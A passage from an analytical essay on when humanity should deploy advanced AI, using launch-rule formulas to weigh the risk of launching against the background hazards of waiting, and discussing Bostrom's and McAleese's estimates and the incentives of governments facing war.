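$$a^*=\frac{\delta}{k+\delta}.$$

With $\delta=0.1$ percent and $k=10$ percent, the planner accepts a risk of about 1 percent. She follows Bostrom's launch rule for equal quality of life, using humanity's risk of extinction instead of an individual's risk of dying and assuming no deaths after launch. Bostrom's planner accepted 19 percent because she also counted everyone who would die of old age while waiting.

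| Hazard while waiting | Risk accepted at launch | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 0.9% | 40 years |
| 0.5% | 4.8% | 24 years |
| 2% | 17% | 11 years |
| 5% | 33% | 4 years |

The hazard rate therefore affects the launch date much more than it affected the research schedule. However, Cook and Corlouer's 2 percent doesn't belong in this formula, because part of it stands for the chance that someone else makes AI safe, which would be a reason to postpone the launch.

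If safety progress stops altogether, $k$ is zero and the planner accepts any risk short of certain failure. That is less strange than it sounds, because a constant hazard makes extinction certain for a civilization that waits forever. However safety progress unfolds, there is also a limit to how long she should wait. Launching today succeeds with probability $1-a(0)$, so she should never wait until the chance of still being around is lower than that:

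$$t^*\le\frac{1}{\delta}\ln\frac{1}{1-a(0)}.$$

With a 50 percent risk from launching AI today, the longest delay that could be worthwhile is about 690 years if the annual hazard from other catastrophes is 0.1 percent, and 35 years if it is 2 percent. The launch rule assumes steady progress in safety research. If researchers expect a breakthrough in ten years, waiting for it can be right even though waiting only one more year would not be worthwhile.

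The formula also assumes that safe AI ends all other dangers. In a discussion under *The discount rate is not zero*, one reader thought the remaining risk of extinction could still be 1 to 5 percent a century. The reply was that a rogue AI would have little chance to grow in a society already full of trustworthy AI systems, which could detect and would vastly outnumber it.

If some danger does remain, let $\delta_0$ be the yearly hazard before launch and $\delta_1$ the hazard after a safe one. A planner who maximizes humanity's expected lifetime then launches at

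$$a^*=\frac{\delta_0-\delta_1}{k+\delta_0}.$$

With $\delta_0$ at 0.1 percent, a remaining risk of 1 to 5 percent a century lowers the acceptable launch risk from 1 percent to between 0.9 and 0.5 percent. If safe AI didn't reduce the hazard, no launch risk would be acceptable, because humanity would have nothing to gain. But a constant hazard after arrival wouldn't change the schedule of a planner who controls only research.

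In Bostrom's model, adding 3 percentage points of pure time preference lowers the risk that the planner accepts from 19 to 16 percent. Adding 3 percentage points to the death rate before launch, from a hazard that AI would end, instead raises the accepted risk to 35 percent, because more people die during the wait. If the extra deaths would continue after a safe launch, the accepted risk is 16 percent, the same as with time preference.

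### Governments with more to fear

Under the launch rule, the acceptable level of risk depends on what other dangers the decision-maker faces. A government that believes it has a 1 percent yearly chance of being destroyed in a war, and cares mainly about its own survival, would launch at a risk of 9 percent. Humanity as a whole might do better to wait until the risk was 1 percent. The government's calculation can be correct given its priorities, but most of the people it puts at risk have no say in the decision.

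This raises the worry that publishing a safety technique could do harm. Suppose an international crisis has convinced the government that the 1 percent hazard it faces is permanent, and the risk from launching is 12 percent. The government waits, and two years later the crisis has passed, the launch risk has fallen to 9.8 percent and the government no longer feels a need to hurry. If someone had published a technique during the crisis that cut the risk from 12 to 8 percent, the government would have launched at once, and the world would have faced an 8 percent risk instead of an eventual risk of about 1 percent.

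The harm depends on the crisis ending in time. If it had lasted, the government would have launched at 9 percent anyway, a year or so later, and the technique would have made that launch slightly safer. So the argument is a reason to think about who will use a technique and when, but not a general reason to keep safety research secret.

### How long humanity could afford to wait

McAleese asks which arrival date for AI would minimize total existential risk. His answer relies on Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as humanity remains vulnerable to it. A step risk comes from a single event, such as the creation of a dangerous technology, and delaying that event does not add to it.

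McAleese guesses that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by one percentage point. Using Ord's figures, he estimates that all state risks together add up to 0.003 percent a year. Waiting a year therefore removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds. He concludes that if state risks were the only other danger, humanity could wait a thousand years without much risk building up.

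Step risks from other technologies are the main reason not to wait that long. Engineered pandemics and the other human-made dangers pose a risk of about 8 percent a century, close to Ord's 10 percent for AI. If safe AI came first, it could help humanity survive the arrival of those technologies. But rushing AI leaves less time to make it safe, so McAleese doesn't think rushing is a reliably good strategy. He prefers to slow down the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones, so that AI could come later without exposing humanity to the other step risks in the meantime. He concedes that the necessary coordination may be hard.

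The best launch date depends heavily on the assumption of steady progress. McAleese defends it by saying that even uneven progress has an average rate, but we can't infer from an average how hard the last few percentage points of risk will be to remove. If risk falls in a straight line and other dangers amount to 0.09 percent a year, the best plan is to wait the full 50 years until AI is completely safe, which gives humanity a 96 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. If progress instead starts at the same pace but each year removes 2 percent of the remaining risk, the best plan is to wait 122 years and launch at a risk of 4 percent, with an 86 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. All of these numbers start from a guess that McAleese calls very uncertain.

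Spreading the step risks evenly over the century may also be wrong. Suppose all 8 percent comes from one technology that will arrive in a known year, and there are hardly any other dangers. If AI could be made almost perfectly safe given enough time, launching before that year is better only if AI risk has already fallen below 8 percent. For the planner who controls only research, a step of this size between the example's two arrival dates would lower the weight on the late date to 0.92 and raise the best early share from 60 to 64 percent.

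A longer wait could also change the risk from AI itself. McAleese expects cheaper computing to let more groups build superintelligent AI, including small ones that can't afford safety teams. But genetic enhancement might produce researchers better able to solve the alignment problem. He thinks a war between great powers could make AI more dangerous even if it never threatened humanity's survival, because countries would find it harder to cooperate and might race each other. A safety fund can't account for that possibility with a discount rate alone. It should give less weight to scenarios where AI arrives late if a war would leave governments unwilling to use any safety research, but more weight if they would still use it and need it more than before.
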